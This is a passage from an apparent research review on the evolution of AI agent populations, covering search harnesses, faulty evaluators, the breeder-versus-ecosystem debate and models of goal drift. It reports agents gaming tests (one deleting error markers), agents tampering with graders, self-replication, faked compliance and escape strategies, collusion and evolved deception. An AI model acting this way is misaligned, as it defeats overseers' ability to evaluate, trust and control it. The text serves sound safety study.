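A much larger comparison found no consistent benefit from the more elaborate methods. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search procedures on three mathematical problems with four language models, using over 3.1 million model responses. Their baseline always edited the best program so far. They then added the parts of OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, in stages.

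The best-ranked procedure, which was almost as simple as the baseline, edited the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier program the other 20%. Its best results had an estimated 91% chance of beating the baseline's on at least seven of the 12 combinations of model and problem. For the full OpenEvolve-style procedures, which included MAP-Elites and islands, the lowest estimate was 3%. But after a correction for the number of procedures tested, even the best-ranked one was not significantly better than the baseline.

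These tests measured final scores, not diversity, and each run had only 160 to 1,600 proposals. Dividing so few proposals among islands leaves each island little time to improve, so islands might be more useful in longer runs. Gupta and colleagues also changed the prompt when they added MAP-Elites, so the effect of MAP-Elites alone is hard to judge. Still, their results show that preserving diversity has drawbacks and does not automatically produce better programs. Which methods help depends on the problem. Occasional edits to random earlier programs improved both larger models' results on the Heilbronn problem but lowered scores in some other cases.

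Gupta and colleagues had more success with variety in the search procedures themselves. They started 12 runs with different procedures, then dropped the lowest-scoring runs in stages, leaving five, then two, then one. This method averaged 85.8%, compared with 84.4% for the baseline with the same total number of proposals.

### Narrowing as a sign of success

A search has to discard most of what it tries, so falling diversity may just mean that a population has found what works. The Core War runs fit this interpretation, since warriors became more alike as they got better at defeating unfamiliar opponents. The simple baseline also did well in Gupta and colleagues' tests, which suggests that a search can often succeed by concentrating on its best program. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 15 language models, the average novelty of a model's proposals was not clearly linked to its final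 performance.

This cannot explain the mutation chains, where the language model returned to the same programs with no score to improve and no other information about whether they worked. When an evaluator is present, such a bias might happen to lead a population towards good programs, especially on familiar problems where common solutions are usually sound, but it might also hold the population back.

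In the two-form example, suppose B is the better form and leaves three times as many copies as A, while edits still turn A into B with probability 0.1 and B into A with probability 0.4. If A makes up 54% of the population, selection cuts its share among the new copies to 28%. Editing then raises it back to 54%, so the population stays there. Even if B left ten times as many copies, A would still make up about 44%. Because edits turn 40% of B's offspring into A, selection among parents can never push A's share below 40%. An evaluator that tests offspring and discards the As before they reproduce would overcome the bias, but it would waste many proposals.

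A neutral run, which uses the same model and prompt but no selection, helps separate these explanations. If the population narrows towards the same forms with and without selection, the operator is probably responsible. If it narrows only with selection, and towards programs that score higher, the narrowing more likely reflects success. Starting again with a different model is a further check, because that model may find better programs that the first rarely generated.

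Even a population that has narrowed for good reasons may have trouble when its target changes. Digital Red Queen changes the target every round by adding an opponent, and removing the diversity grid hurt performance most in the later rounds. This fits the idea that variety matters more when the target keeps changing, although the later rounds were also harder because each warrior faced more opponents.

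## Who judges the variants: test scores, human breeders and open environments

Directed variation moves a population towards whatever its evaluator rewards, including anything it rewards by mistake. People write the test in most of the systems described so far, but nobody writes one in Tierra. Researchers disagree about which of these cases future AI agents will resemble, and how dangerous that would be.

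### Searching towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao add a faulty evaluator to the model they use to compare rates of adaptation. The true optimum is the probability that action a succeeds, but the evaluator now keeps the variants closest to a different target. The agents also learn towards that target. The environment still determines how many offspring each individual leaves, and the adapted lineage still behaves optimally from the start.

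Their Theorem 5 has three parts:

1. Measured against the target, the agents' regret falls as fast as it would with a correct evaluator, and faster still if they generate more variants.
2. Measured against the environment, their regret settles at the growth regret of the target, which is above zero.
3. The adapted lineage gradually replaces the agents, and the regret of the whole population falls at a long-run rate of twice the target's growth regret.

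Suppose the true optimum is 0.60 and the agents start at 0.50. A target of 0.55 has a growth regret of 0.6 × log(0.60/0.55) + 0.4 × log(0.40/0.45), or 0.0051. A target of 0.40 has a growth regret of 0.081.

| | Target 0.55 | Target 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' true regret at the start | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Agents' true regret at the target | 0.005 | 0.081 |
| Long-run rate at which the population's regret falls | 0.010 | 0.162 |
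| Generations for the adapted lineage to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population | about 1,800 | about 114 |

With the learning and search settings of the earlier example, the agents take about six generations to cover nine tenths of the distance to either target if they generate one variant each time, and about four if they generate ten. The extra variants bring them to the wrong behaviour sooner but don't speed up the correction.

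The smaller error, a target of 0.55, lasts much longer. This target is better than the agents' starting point, so their real growth improves along with their score. The adapted lineage has an average advantage of only half a percent per generation, which is hard to detect because its size relative to the agents' lineage rises by 9% in generations when action a succeeds and falls by 11% when action b succeeds. The target of 0.40 quadruples the agents' regret from its starting level, and selection removes them about 16 times as fast as it does with the 0.55 target.

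In the long run, both errors reduce the population's size by the same factor. Once the adapted lineage has taken over, every individual descends from the one in 10,000 that behaved well at the start. With either target, the population is then about a ten-thousandth of the size it would have reached if all the initial individuals had behaved well.

The correction depends on that surviving lineage. If no program behaves well at the start, selection has nothing to spread, and the population's regret stays at the target's level. Selection by the evaluator alone has the same result, because it would discard a program at 0.60 in favour of one at the target. Many model-guided searches also keep only a few dozen programs, too few to include a lineage that makes up one in 10,000. To have this safeguard, developers would have to keep some programs that the faulty test did not select, and make the number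 of copies those programs leave depend on results outside the test.

### Programs that game their tests

Random mutation is enough to exploit a faulty test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolving programs that subverted researchers' intentions or exposed unnoticed bugs. In one case, Avida organisms behaved differently under test than they did in the main population, so the test no longer measured what the researcher intended. Some mutants happened to respond differently to the test conditions and left more descendants, without any language model reading the test or planning a way around it. In the digital primordial soup, programs that stopped early only when the system was checking their answers evolved in much the same way.

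The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a directed version of the same problem. Lo and Zhao describe an evaluation that used markers in the agent's logs to detect hallucinated tool use, in which an agent reports using a tool that it never ran. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers without fixing the fault.

These two failures need different fixes. The Avida organisms responded to a difference between the test and their normal environment, so the test needed to resemble that environment more closely. The coding agent could change the markers used to measure it, so they should have been somewhere it could not edit.

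A language model that reads the relevant code might find such a trick in one edit, while random mutation would need many trials. But no one seems to have compared the two operators on the same faulty test. Directed edits don't always make gaming more common, since reward hacking became less common over the run in AIDE².

Agents can attack an evaluator without any evolution. A companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. With Lamarckian inheritance, an agent that learned such a trick could pass it on to all its successors.

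### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a warning about "evolvable AI" in PNAS. In the abstract, they distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. FunSearch and the Darwin Gödel Machine fit the breeder scenario. Tierra is a small, confined ecosystem, and its parasites support the paper's claim that selfish replication leads to cheating even among very simple programs.

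Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about breeding as well as ecosystems. Farmers have mostly bred animals for traits that don't affect whether people can control them, such as fur colour, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, they also warn that any imperfect control of reproduction will select most strongly for traits that allow escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. An AI wouldn't need superior intelligence to do harm, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

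The paper also predicts that inherited learning and design will make AI evolve unusually fast. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes one way this could happen. A language model could work out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find existing code that provides them. Bacteria do something similar when they acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria instead of evolving them through mutation.

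Experimental evidence on speed is more limited. Measured gains from directed variation come mostly from breeder systems and are often small at equal budgets. The argument about borrowed code is stronger in one respect, because an agent that copies a finished program can skip the intermediate steps that evolving EQU required in Avida.

### Boudry's case for domestication

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but sees little sign that it is close. In an earlier paper, he and the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that people domesticate AI by selecting it for traits such as obedience. They say in the abstract, which appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it.

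Müller, Steels and Szathmáry presented the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people choose its benchmarks, so people still determine which agents reproduce. He also rejects the argument that control disappears once many users and companies copy and modify open models. He counts the breeding of medieval crops as domestication, even though thousands of farmers with different preferences did it. Varied preferences might even make it less likely that all AI systems evolve towards one selfish type. If criminals breed AI for attacks, he blames their intentions for the harm, just as he would blame tobacco companies for the harm from addictive cigarettes.

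Comparing people to breeders explains well who controls reproduction, but breeders get the traits that the test rewards, which may not be the traits they want. One agent deleted the markers used to detect its errors, which no one had intended. Human intentions explain why someone built that test, but not why the agent exploited it.

Boudry and Friederich also assume, in their argument about direction, that humans direct the evolution. When an agent writes its own successor, the system that people are trying to domesticate does part of the directing. The more of this work agents do, the less reassuring it is that an intelligence directs the process.

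Boudry points out that chess computers have far surpassed human players without any loss of control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation must either come from programmers or evolve through thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess computers are a limited comparison because they choose moves in a game, while a coding agent can run commands and edit files. His figure of thousands of generations assumes blind selection, and directed variation might need far fewer, though no one has measured how many.

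### The reply and the rejoinder

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism, and Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026. They invoke the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Because society could collapse, they want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

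Müller and colleagues also cite two experiments on self-replication. In one, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, language models exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies of themselves. Müller's group acknowledges that this ability did not evolve, but argues that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. For the copies to evolve, they would also have to persist, differ in heritable ways, and leave more or fewer copies of their own because of those differences.

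In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that precaution has downsides too. He argues that resistance to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. He accepts that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour without understanding its inner workings, but says dog breeders did the same for thousands of years.

His main objection concerns deception. A moth whose wing pattern fools predators leaves more offspring, so the genes for that pattern spread. He argues that a deployed language model gains no such reproductive advantage from deception, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. He therefore regards deceptive output as an imitation of human text.

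Selection takes place during a model's development. If one version passes a safety test by appearing better than it is, developers are more likely to release it and build on it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's score directly affects how often it becomes a parent. A false result can therefore affect how many copies a system leaves, whether or not the system wants anything.

The two sides agree more on policy than on how great the danger is. Boudry supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. If some did escape, he expects a long arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey, but acknowledges that early humans drove several large species to extinction.

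### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose checking every agent system for five properties. The table applies these properties to Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
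|---|---|---|
| Replicates or starts new instances by itself | Yes | No, a fixed outer program manages the process |
| Passes on lasting changes | Yes, in its instructions | Yes, in its code and prompts |
| Has a source of variation | Random errors | Self-edits |
| Faces selection | Competition for memory and processor time | Scores on benchmarks that people chose |
| Can act on its wider environment | No, it stays inside a simulated computer | Very little, because it runs in a sandbox |

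The Darwin Gödel Machine could gain the missing properties quite easily if someone gave its agents cloud accounts and let them start their own copies. Tierra's programs have no comparable way out of their simulated computer. Assessing the language model alone would not reveal this change, because it is in the surrounding system.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, merged models and deployment settings. They would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud resources or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require that variants be revocable and that shutdown tests be specified in advance. Most of these rules are yes-or-no, and none sets a threshold for how much selection or how many generations should count as dangerous, but lineage records would provide the data for setting one.

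### AI that depends on human help

In Theorem 5, selection on real outcomes eventually corrects the agents' mistake because the model defines good behaviour as whatever makes a lineage grow fastest. What helps an AI lineage grow may not help people, and Lo and Zhao separate the two in their coevolution model. An aligned AI instance uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to humans, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make copies.

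If helping people only slows replication, selection will remove it. Lo and Zhao identify one way it could survive. Instances that share weights or infrastructure may all fail at once, and humans may then prefer to restore those that have been useful. Alignment would act as insurance, slowing replication in normal times but improving the chance of being restored after a failure.

Let d be the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation. When humans restore instances after failures but give no other rewards, the share of aligned behaviour that maximises a lineage's long-run growth is

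aligned share = d/c − (1 − d) × (1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

Here s is the accuracy with which humans direct their help to aligned instances, where 0.5 means they make no distinction. The lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to what humans can do for it, is h. A result below zero means no alignment, and one above 1 means full alignment. With d = 0.05 and c = 0.10, the formula gives these shares:

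| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-restoration (h) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 45% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.5% |

Dependence on people is therefore not enough to keep an AI aligned. If humans choose correctly three times out of four, alignment almost disappears even when the AI cannot recover without them. But selection favours full alignment if the extra reward that aligned instances receive in normal times makes up for what they lose by helping.

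Population growth can also weaken the insurance. If humans can provide only a fixed amount of help, each instance gets less as the number of instances grows, which raises h even if the AI's technology stays the same. People also have an incentive to leave targeting to others, because everyone may benefit from aligned AI while only some do the work of evaluating it. The share of alignment that selection favours may still be too small to keep the human population from declining.

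### Penalties that favour pretence or escape

Lo and Zhao also model human breeders directly, this time without shared failures or rewards. An evaluator classifies each AI instance and reduces the number of copies left by those it judges self-directed. The four heritable types are openly self-directed, compliant, "display" and "escape". The display type accepts a disadvantage to look aligned while remaining self-directed, and the escape type accepts one to replicate outside human control.

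In the example, complying reduces an instance's copies by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%. The evaluator misclassifies one in ten compliant or openly self-directed instances. The table shows each type's growth relative to an instance with no such losses or penalties.

| Reduction in copies | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
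| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliance is the better strategy only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty does not offset the disadvantage of complying. When the evaluator misjudges compliant instances, a stronger penalty harms them so much that pretending to comply becomes the better strategy.

Better evaluation widens this range. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5% and nothing else changed, compliance would beat display and escape at every penalty, and would beat open self-direction at any penalty above about 11%. But if display were less of a burden than compliance, no penalty could make compliance win. The example also qualifies the claim that imperfect control always selects most strongly for escape, because an evaluator that makes errors can still favour genuine compliance if the penalty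 is moderate and display and escape are more burdensome than compliance.

Alignment that people establish through control may not last once control ends. Suppose that people then help AI instances whether or not they are aligned, and that complying reduces an instance's reproduction by 5% per generation. If one human generation spans 50 AI generations, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed instances falls over that time to about 0.95^50, or 8%, of its starting value.

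With continued targeted help, the aligned share can decline so slowly that good behaviour soon after release is weak evidence of how a population will behave later. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which the average aligned share would eventually settle at 0.48, 0.20 or 0.38. In all three, it remained at 0.87 or higher over the first human generation after control ended.

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because several of the quantities are hard to estimate. The penalty model also includes all four types from the start, so it can show which type would win but not how long a variation operator would take to produce it. Directed variation could make either pretence or compliance appear sooner, depending on what the operator tends to propose.

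### What evidence would decide

The most important question is whether AI agents can keep reproducing after people stop paying for them and repairing them. A single act of self-copying does not show this. A stronger test would put agents in a sealed network, withdraw human help, and record how long they persisted and whether their copies inherited useful differences. If populations regularly died out, Boudry's view that AI remains domesticated would be more convincing. If they grew, control over their reproduction would depend mainly on how well the test environment contained them.

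A separate question is whether deception increases the number of copies an agent leaves. Boudry says a genuinely Darwinian account would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness both heritable and useful. Researchers could test this with lineage records by measuring deception with checks that played no part in selection, then calculating its covariance with the number of successors, as in the Price equation. A positive covariance would mean that selection favoured deception, even if every developer opposed it.

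Breeding experiments could also test whether selection for ability weakens control. Researchers could select some populations for coding skill alone, others for skill and obedience, and compare both with populations whose parents they chose at random. They would have to measure obedience with fresh tests that the agents could not read or edit.

Whether stronger penalties help also depends on how much performance agents lose by complying and by pretending to comply. Developers could estimate these losses by training groups of agents to comply, to fake compliance or to evade a test, and comparing how much performance each group lost. Repeating this with random and model-guided variation would also show which produces fake compliance first.

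## Whether goal drift becomes more predictable

A forecast of goal drift covers which way a trait will move, how far, and how much the result will vary between repeated runs. It can be good on one of these and poor on another. Researchers may be nearly certain that a population will become less careful, for example, without being able to predict by how much.

Operator bias, selection and chance all contribute to goal drift. Repeating a run many times separates chance from the other two, because the effects of chance vary between runs while bias and selection keep acting in the same direction. Neutral runs, which are runs without selection, then separate bias from selection.

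In a simple model of how a steady bias affects a forecast, the operator raises a trait by 0.01 per generation on average, and chance adds an independent random step with a standard deviation of 0.05 each generation. The average change grows in proportion to the number of generations, but the spread between runs grows only with the square root of that number.

| Generations | Average change | Spread between runs (standard deviation) | Chance that a run has moved upwards |
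|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 58% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 84% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 98% |

The direction of drift becomes easier to forecast over time, but the position becomes harder. An operator that pulls programs towards a favoured form, as language models often do when they edit repeatedly, can also make position easier to forecast. If it closes a tenth of the remaining distance each generation, with the same random steps, the spread of positions never exceeds about 0.11.

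Directed variation can make drift more predictable if its bias stays the same and someone has measured it. Random mutation may also have a steady bias, as it does towards simpler behaviours in Avida.

### Mutation bias in biology

Biologists have studied whether knowing which mutations are common helps to predict how a population will adapt. It may help because, although selection determines which mutations spread, it can only act on those that have occurred. The evolutionary biologist Arlin Stoltzfus has long argued that the order in which mutations occur can steer adaptation.

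If helpful mutations are rare, the first to get established usually takes over, so when one of two equally helpful mutations arises four times as often as the other, it takes over in about 80% of runs. Two independent runs then have the same outcome 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50% if the mutations were equally common. If the rarer mutation helps twice as much, it is about twice as likely to survive its early generations, and the more common one takes over in only two thirds of runs. In large populations, where many helpful mutations compete at once, the outcome depends more on the size of the benefit and less on how often each mutation arises.

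*Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions* (Cano, Payne, Stoltzfus and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on thousands of adaptive changes in yeast and two species of bacteria. In all three species, each type of mutation appeared among the adaptive changes roughly in proportion to how often it arose. The model predicted particular changes considerably better in some species than in others.

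For a language model, the equivalent measurement is to sample many edits of the same parent and count how often each kind appears. These counts should help most in predicting drift when several edits would score about equally well, because the outcome then depends mainly on which edits the model tends to propose.

### Twenty agents in a market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used neutral runs to separate selection from operator bias in populations of language-model agents. The 20 agents in each population all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions the model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

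Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In the accuracy market, they were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, they paid one unit for each token of output, with no fine for wrong answers. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent took its place. Claude created the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, chosen at random. The neutral condition had no money. Each round, the researchers replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of random survivors.

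Under these rules, an agent breaks even at 80% accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens per answer in the second. The two markets were also about equally harsh at first, since an average first-round agent, with 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer, would lose about 215 units a round in the first and 210 in the second.

Each condition had ten runs. The table shows averages for the first and last rounds, and how many of the 20 founding agents still had descendants at the end.

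| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Surviving founding lineages | Largest lineage's share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market never penalized it. Late prompts there included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations. No agent could have planned this, because the agents had no memory, received no feedback, and were never told how the market rewarded them. The model rewriting their prompts wasn't told either.

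The direction of change was highly repeatable. No run in either market changed in the opposite direction from the average on either trait, and every accuracy-market run ended with higher accuracy and more tokens than every token-market run. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral runs, though chance alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 founding lineages in a typical neutral run.

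The rise from 38% to 67% in the neutral runs is harder to interpret. It was statistically significant before correction for the study's 12 tests (p = 0.039) but not after (p = 0.117). Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some bias in the rewriting, perhaps towards longer, more careful prompts. Such a bias would matter for the other results. Final accuracy in the accuracy market was significantly above the neutral level, but token use was not, so selection may not explain the rise from 312 to 443 tokens.

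Subtracting the neutral average gives a rough estimate of the operator's effect. By that estimate, the operator would account for about half of the accuracy market's gain. Selection in the token market would have overcome the operator's tendency to raise accuracy, since accuracy there ended 57 percentage points below the neutral level. The estimate is rough because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and because the neutral runs replaced about 48 agents each before the final round, compared with about 19 in the accuracy market, so their prompts had been rewritten more.

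The experiment was also short. Even in the token market, each place in the population was refilled only about two and a half times on average. The average agent there was still using 160 tokens, well above the break-even point, so the population had probably not finished adapting. Results over such a short period can't establish how well anyone could forecast drift over hundreds of generations.

A forecast made with one language model may also fail with another. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which agents could give resources to one another and new agents received advice from the more successful half of the previous generation. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. Without neutral runs, Vallinder and Hughes could not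 tell how much of the change came from selection and how much from the way each model rewrote strategies.

### Correlated traits and Lande's equation

Accuracy fell in the token market because agents that wrote less also calculated less reliably. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Biologists call such traits correlated, and the standard tool for predicting how they evolve together is an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979:

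change in trait means = Gβ

Here β lists the direct effect of each trait on relative fitness with the other traits held constant. G is a table of how much the traits vary and how closely they vary together, counting only the part of the variation that offspring inherit. For two traits, the equation becomes

change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

change in trait 2 = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the variances of the two traits, and G₁₂ is their covariance. Each trait changes because of selection on itself and on the other trait.

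For an example close to the market experiment, let trait 1 be token use and trait 2 be accuracy, both measured in standard deviations. Each trait has an inherited variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8.

| Direct selection | β for tokens | β for accuracy | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For fewer tokens only | −0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| For fewer tokens and higher accuracy | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.34 | −0.20 |
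| For higher accuracy only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the second row, selection directly favours accuracy, but accuracy still falls. The reward for accuracy would have to double to 0.4 just to hold accuracy steady. Developers could face the same problem if they add a small bonus for good conduct to a strong incentive for speed.

Lande's equation leaves out operator bias, so a forecast for a biased operator needs an extra term for the average change in a neutral run, which has no selection. Neutral runs can also help to estimate G. In Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral runs, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.78. Someone who knew this correlation and the payment rule could have predicted that accuracy would fall.

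They could have done so only because they recorded accuracy. An unmeasured trait will change unnoticed if it is correlated with one under selection. If selection acts on the unmeasured trait itself, forecasts for the measured traits correlated with it will also be wrong. In the last row of the table, for example, a researcher who recorded only token use would see it rise by 0.40 even though nothing rewarded longer answers.

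Measuring everything is unrealistic because G has three distinct entries for two traits and 210 for 20, and nobody has a complete list of an agent's traits. Some correlations in language models have surprised researchers. Pilgrim and colleagues cite the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in many unrelated situations. They chose token use and accuracy for their experiment because the link was already well known.

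G can also change as a population evolves, because selection removes some of the variation and new edits add more. The correlation was similar in all three conditions of the market experiment (0.78 to 0.82), but those populations went through only a few rounds of replacement. A self-edit that gave agents a calculator could eliminate the correlation by letting them give short answers that are also correct.

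### Drift through an agent's own experience

Agents can also drift without selection between them, by adapting to their own record of which choices were rewarded. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents mathematical problems to solve either with a coding tool, which subtracted 0.7 units from their reward, or by reasoning alone, which subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The agents worked through rounds of easy problems, with their earlier choices and rewards added to the prompt, and then attempted hard ones.

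Using the tool, which takes an extra 0.5 units, is worthwhile on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points. On a hard problem, an increase of ten points is enough. The agents therefore learned a lesson from easy problems that was reasonable for those problems but often wrong for hard ones.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems |
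|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The researchers used two training methods, DPO and GRPO, to encourage tool use. All four versions drifted in the same direction, but the size of the drift was harder to predict. The two with extra training used the tool more than the original Qwen model at first, but their tool use then fell by more, and both ended with lower accuracy. Accuracy also changed unevenly from round to round. The DPO version's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 43.3% in two rounds, rose to 52.2% in the next and then fell again.

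The word "tipping" fits a second experiment better. Eight agents each decided whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them did. Success multiplied a colluder's capital by 1.2 and failure multiplied it by 0.8, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each round, every agent could see what the others had done. Over three rounds, collusion became more common when two or four colluders were enough, but declined, often to almost nothing, when six or eight were needed.

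Outcomes near such a threshold depend heavily on early luck. In the version trained against collusion with GRPO, the collusion rate was initially 35.7% when four colluders were needed. If eight agents each colluded independently with that probability, about 84% of groups would have at least two colluders in the first round, 31% would have at least four, and 3% would have at least six. It would therefore be fairly easy to forecast a single group's direction with a threshold of two or six, and much harder with four. In one group that Han and colleagues traced, five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

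Training held up in one of Han and colleagues' tests, a bargaining game in which each agent had to push a shared value in an assigned direction, up or down. They counted how many agents failed to do so. Over six rounds, these violations stayed low in a model trained with DPO but rose in the untrained version and in GPT-4.1 mini. Drift is therefore not inevitable when agents learn from experience, although Han and colleagues emphasise how fragile alignment is.

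*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instructions after competing for contracts. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities. A client chose between bids based only on the bidders' claims, and an auditor that could see the profiles counted the false claims. The experiment covered 50 scenarios and six models, and GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

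When the instructions did not mention deception, the share of conversational turns containing a falsehood rose in all six models after the rewrite. For GPT-5, it rose from 64% to 78%, and the win rate rose from 6% to 48%. Before any rewriting, however, 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model, so the agents mostly did more of what they were already doing.

Ying and colleagues' experiment does not test their claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Each agent rewrote its instructions only once, and the researchers did not introduce a few honest agents into a population of deceptive ones. The paper's "neutral" condition also differs from a neutral run, because the agents still tried to win and could see their results. Asking the models to rewrite their instructions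 without any results to learn from would show how much of the increase came from operator bias.

Agents told to prioritise honesty could still win. After a rewrite under that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract and told falsehoods in about 40% of turns, although the auditor counted more separate false claims per session than before. Honest strategies transferred less well to new scenarios. Across nine of these, Qwen won every contract with a strategy evolved for deception and 67% with one evolved for honesty. If this pattern is general, selection across varied tasks would favour deception more than a test on a single task would suggest.

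### How long learned conduct lasts

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, derive an explicit forecast for one kind of drift. Their agents choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and they learn from how often each choice has brought a reward. Suppose an agent has met a situation N times among people who always rewarded following the rule. It then enters a training environment that rewards only task completion. After n encounters there, with no initial preference either way, the probability that it breaks the rule is

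(1 + n) / (2 + N + n)

The probability of breaking the rule reaches one half when n equals N, so an agent with 1,000 good experiences needs 1,000 bad ones before it breaks the rule more often than not.

The first violation comes much sooner. Early on, the nth encounter has roughly an n / N chance of a violation, and these chances add up to about n² / 2N over the first n encounters. The median time to the first violation is therefore about √(2N ln 2) encounters.

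| Good experiences (N) | Encounters until violations are the more common choice | Median encounters until the first violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The timing of the first violation is also harder to predict. With N = 1,000, the same formula implies that a single monitored agent's first violation comes between about the 15th and 70th encounters in 80% of cases. If 100 copies act at each encounter, the median time to the first violation falls from 37 encounters to about four. The first violation in a large deployment would thus come long before the typical agent had changed.

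Memory makes a large difference. If each encounter moves an agent's behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever that encounter rewarded, violations become the more common choice after at most seven consecutive encounters that reward them, no matter how many good experiences came before.

Brennan and colleagues tested the forecasts on small neural networks that had first been given about 139 good experiences of every situation. The formula predicts a violation rate of about 14% after 21 encounters per situation in the task-only environment. A network that trained to predict the rewarded action and kept revisiting its whole history reached 12%. The same kind of network, when trained only on its newest experience, broke the rule more than 97% of the time after fewer than four encounters. A network that learned to repeat its own rewarded actions and also revisited its history did not start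 breaking the rule. An accurate forecast therefore requires knowing how an agent learns and what it retains.

Behaviour in unfamiliar situations was less intuitive. The researchers raised the value of the task to twice the highest level in training, in situations where people never rewarded breaking the rule. One network that had trained only on its newest experience broke the rule with a probability of 8%. Adding an input that marked the forbidden situations raised that probability to 43% in an otherwise identical network. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on language models, which would show whether any of these patterns carry over.

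### Agents that protect their goals

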